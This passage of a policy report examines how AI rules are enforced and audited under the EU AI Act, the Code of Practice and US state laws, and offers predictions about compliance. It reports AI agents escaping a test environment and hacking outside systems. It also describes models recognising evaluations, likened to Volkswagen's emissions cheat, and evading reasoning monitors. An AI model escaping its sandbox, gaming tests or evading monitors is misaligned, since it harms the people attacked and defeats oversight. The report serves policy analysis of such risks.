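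The market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act in each country, can do much more. They can demand a provider's documentation and training data, test its system and, under certain conditions, inspect the source code. They can also order the provider to fix the system or take it off the market. If the provider built the system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office generally takes over this role. Orrick reports that the amendment clarified the AI Office's inspection powers.

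It is uncertain whether the authorities will use these powers. The amendment, as published in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, cites delays in setting up national enforcement as a reason for changing the Act. By November 2026, member states were at least comparing their experience of market surveillance, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000, less than a New York employer could owe for a year without an audit. Many providers of hiring tools may be small enough to qualify for the lower limit.

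Regular checks may matter more than the size of the fines. Random rechecks were part of the reforms that led Gujarat's auditors to report much more honestly. The Act doesn't require such rechecks, but it lets authorities choose hiring tools at random and test them against their providers' claims. If authorities did this from December 2027 and published the results, the predictions about false claims could well prove too pessimistic.

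## Predictions for general-purpose AI models

A hiring tool sold in the EU will need a CE mark, but the general-purpose AI model inside it will not. Conformity assessment checks a product against the requirements for its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose, since it can be used to write software, answer medical questions and rank job applicants. The AI Act therefore gives the developers of these models separate duties and doesn't require them to get an outside body's approval before release.

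### The Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has generally required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

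Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright work much like checklists, and the transparency chapter comes with a form to fill in. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, each developer writes a safety framework that explains which dangers the developer will test for, which results would be too dangerous, and what it would then do. The developer therefore writes much of the list that others will use to judge it.

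The Commission lists 21 signatories to the EU code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. TechInformed noted that the early list included no Chinese companies. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

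### Four months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the EU could examine a model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in 2026, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

On 2 August the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a large company as 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as under the high-risk rules. The Commission can also withdraw a model from the market. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as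 the Commission's first tool of choice.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

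Two incidents soon tested the new powers. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a report carried by Euronext, officials said both developers had told the Commission before the incidents became public.

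The AI Office considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews report. In November, Uuk reported further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

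The Act may not cover these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. Its duties for models with systemic risk apply once a developer puts a model on the market, but OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). If the duties exclude such models, the Act has a serious coverage gap. Target's attackers used a similar gap when they entered through a billing system for which the card standard didn't require a second login step.

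### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must also cover models that developers use only internally, so SB 53 may apply to cases that the EU law does not cover.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

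The fines in California and New York are small compared with the EU's. California can fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, and New York has the same limit for a first violation. That limit is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the New York law covers.

There is no equivalent federal law. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge that includes independent audits, but Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

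### What developers have published about training data

The duty to summarise training content is the easiest for outsiders to check, because developers must publish the summary on a standard template. Copyright holders and others are supposed to use it to find out whether a model contains their work. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began, and none came from a major developer.

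The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which produced that study, has continued its count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and in its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models that seemed to need one but had none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| Early December | 80 | 46 |

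Many developers published summaries as the start of enforcement approached, before the EU had fined anyone. But the share of models with a summary was about 66% in August and 63% in December. Between those months, the lab decided to count some closely related models separately, which could explain why the share did not rise.

The lab had also graded 64 of the summaries by December, and the median grade for usefulness was C. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft got higher than a C for usefulness, while the French start-up Pleias got an A+. In August the lab reported that most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as a source without saying which version they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled, although the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content.

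The lab accused most developers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. Its grades reflect its own reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient. But even if the form looks complete, a copyright holder can't use a summary that doesn't name the websites or the version of the archive.

### Safety frameworks that promise little and change often

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

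These scores show how little an auditor could hold a developer to. Many of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development, and a developer can hardly violate wording like that. The scores don't measure what developers do in practice, and they don't show that anyone broke the law, because neither the EU nor California requires developers to meet the 65 criteria.

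Developers can also change their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and checked whether the developers' own announcements or change lists identified each important change. Developers had published such accounts for eight of the revisions. These accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes in those revisions, and did not cover 30% even in general terms.

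Google DeepMind, for example, originally illustrated one of its danger thresholds with a doubling of the pace of AI research. It removed the number from the new version but announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall. If we include these additions, slightly less than half of all changes were weakenings. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu relates this to Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling but doesn't claim that the developers meant to hide anything.

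The exact percentages are uncertain. A Claude model first classified the changes, other runs and models checked the results, and Zhu was the only human who classified any. The models' classifications often differed on whether an announcement identified a change clearly or only vaguely.

Zhu also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition had new questions and covered different companies.

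### Rare disasters and missing tests

The worst harms from these models may be very rare, which would make it hard to learn whether a rule prevents them. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a new rule halves that chance. The probability of going ten years without a disaster is 90% with the rule and 82% without it, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the rule had helped. Researchers will have to study near misses instead, such as the July incidents.

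There is also no agreed test of whether a model is safe. Gujarat's auditors could compare the particles in a factory's smoke with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

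A model may also change after its assessment, as certified chips and software do. Developers often release a new version within months and can give an existing model new tools or instructions without retraining it. An annual audit may therefore describe a model that few people still use.

### The cars that recognised their test

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, a problem that regulators have already faced with cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in nearly half a million diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected a test from the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. A laboratory test is easy to recognise because nobody steers while the car's wheels turn on rollers.

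During a test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the extra pollution from these cars would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

Official laboratory tests had missed the problem for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found it in 2014 by driving three diesel cars fitted with measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. According to the EPA, the company admitted what it had done only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

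OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, suggests that AI developers have a similar problem. The November 2026 card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Those scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognised more of the tests.

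The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when it believes the situation is real. Investigators could eventually read Volkswagen's code, but it is much harder to determine from a model's internals why it behaved as it did.

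For cars, the solution was road testing, which the EU has required for new models since 2017. An equivalent for AI would be to examine a sample of what a model does for real users, with private details removed. This would work for common faults, such as lying about whether a task is finished. It would work less well for rare dangers, because it is unacceptable to wait until someone tries to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model would help.

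### More summaries, but few useful ones

By the end of 2027, at least 75% of the models that the AI Accountability Lab believes need a training-data summary will have one, but the median grade for usefulness will be C+ or lower. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025, and filling in a template takes little work. But they have a reason to leave out the websites they used, because naming them could help copyright holders sue.

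The evidence for low grades is fairly strong, because almost every large developer already follows this pattern, but the evidence for the rise to 75% is weak, because the share did not grow in the first months of enforcement. The lab's tracker will show whether either figure is wrong. A large fine for a vague summary would probably raise the grades most, judging by how French websites responded to the cookie fines.

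### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

When developers describe the revisions they publish in 2027 and 2028, they will fail to clearly identify at least half of the important changes. The figure was 64% in Zhu's study. It was 60% for revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for those completed after, so the law had no visible effect, though the comparison included only eight revisions.

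The evidence for this prediction is moderate. California requires developers to justify important changes to their frameworks, and the EU's code requires a list explaining how and why the framework changed, but developers can satisfy both with general statements. Zhu proposes requiring them to list every important change. The prediction fails if researchers apply the same method to at least eight new revisions and get a figure below 50%. That could easily happen if more developers publish a marked-up copy showing every edit, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions.

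### What the Illinois audits will find

In at least 80% of the Illinois audits for 2028 whose results become public, the auditor will conclude that the developer followed its safety framework in all important respects. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors passed about 85% of readings, many of them wrongly. Vague frameworks will also make the audits easy to pass.

The evidence is weak, because nobody has carried out such an audit yet and the law may cover fewer than ten developers. The prediction is wrong if more than a fifth of the audits published by the end of 2029 report a serious failure. Because there may be so few audits, a single serious failure could disprove the prediction.

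A high pass rate could mean that the auditors were lenient or that the developers kept their promises. To find out which, a regulator would need a second team to recheck some of the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Who will discover the next incidents

Fewer than a quarter of the serious incidents that become public by the end of 2029 will first come to light through required audits or regulators' own tests. Developers, their staff, victims and independent researchers will find the rest. In earlier cases, university researchers exposed Volkswagen's software and the ROCA flaw, and the Justice Department told Target about its breach. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported the July incidents to the Commission.

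This is the best-supported of the five predictions. It would be wrong if auditors or regulators were the first to find at least a quarter of the incidents in a list of 20 or more. If it is correct, protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers matters at least as much as auditing. Audits could still be useful, because a developer watches its models every day and so has more chances to find incidents first than an auditor who may come once a year, and a good audit may prevent incidents that nobody ever hears about.

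### Behaviour in tests and in real use

Most models will break their developers' rules more often in real use than in similar tests that they show signs of recognising. This prediction is based on the Volkswagen case and the growing signs that models recognise tests. The evidence is weak, because we can infer little about how a trained model behaves from a car company's fraud.

Testing this prediction requires matching the tasks in safety tests to those in real use. Safety tests often try to provoke bad behaviour, so without matched tasks a model could look worse in tests than in real use even if it were cheating on the tests. The prediction fails if the first study to compare at least five models on matched tasks finds more violations in real use than in tests for fewer than half of them. If nobody publishes such a study by the end of 2029, the prediction will remain untested, and buyers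 will have little reason to trust the test results.

### Could audits with deep access do better?

There is good reason to think audits of these models could work better than most earlier checks. Few companies build the largest models, so regulators can examine each one closely, which they could never do with millions of websites. An auditor with deep access could also look beyond a company's paperwork by reading training records, interviewing staff, studying a model's internal workings and running the same test thousands of times on a copy. Some of this work might reveal whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

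In the EU, someone other than the developer could choose and pay the auditor. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August 2026, under which the Commission can appoint independent experts and specify how a developer must give access to a model. These rules, together with large fines and the power to recall a model, resemble the reforms that made Gujarat's audits more honest.

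On the other hand, these powers will have no effect unless the AI Office uses them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or about one for each company that got a request in August. The unit would also have to compete with developers to hire people who understand the models. An open letter to EU leaders, reported by Uuk, warns that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

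Even with deep access, auditors may look in the wrong place, as the ROCA flaw suggests. Private auditors who hope for repeat business may also avoid upsetting developers, especially since there are few to work for.

Another dispute is whether evaluators should need a government licence. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would not require one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic agreed to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

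Licensing could keep out unqualified evaluators, and the risk of losing a licence could deter leniency. But the threat of losing the right to audit did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest before the reform, and Common Criteria laboratories seem to have had little reason to fear losing their right to evaluate. Licensing may therefore achieve little unless a regulator also rechecks audits and acts on what it finds.

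Licensing auditors could do harm if it kept out unlicensed researchers. The university teams that exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions and the ROCA vulnerability were not official evaluators, and they needed no permission because they could rent a car or buy a chip. But independent researchers often can't examine an unreleased AI model without the developer's consent. A law could require licences for official auditors and still guarantee access for unlicensed researchers.
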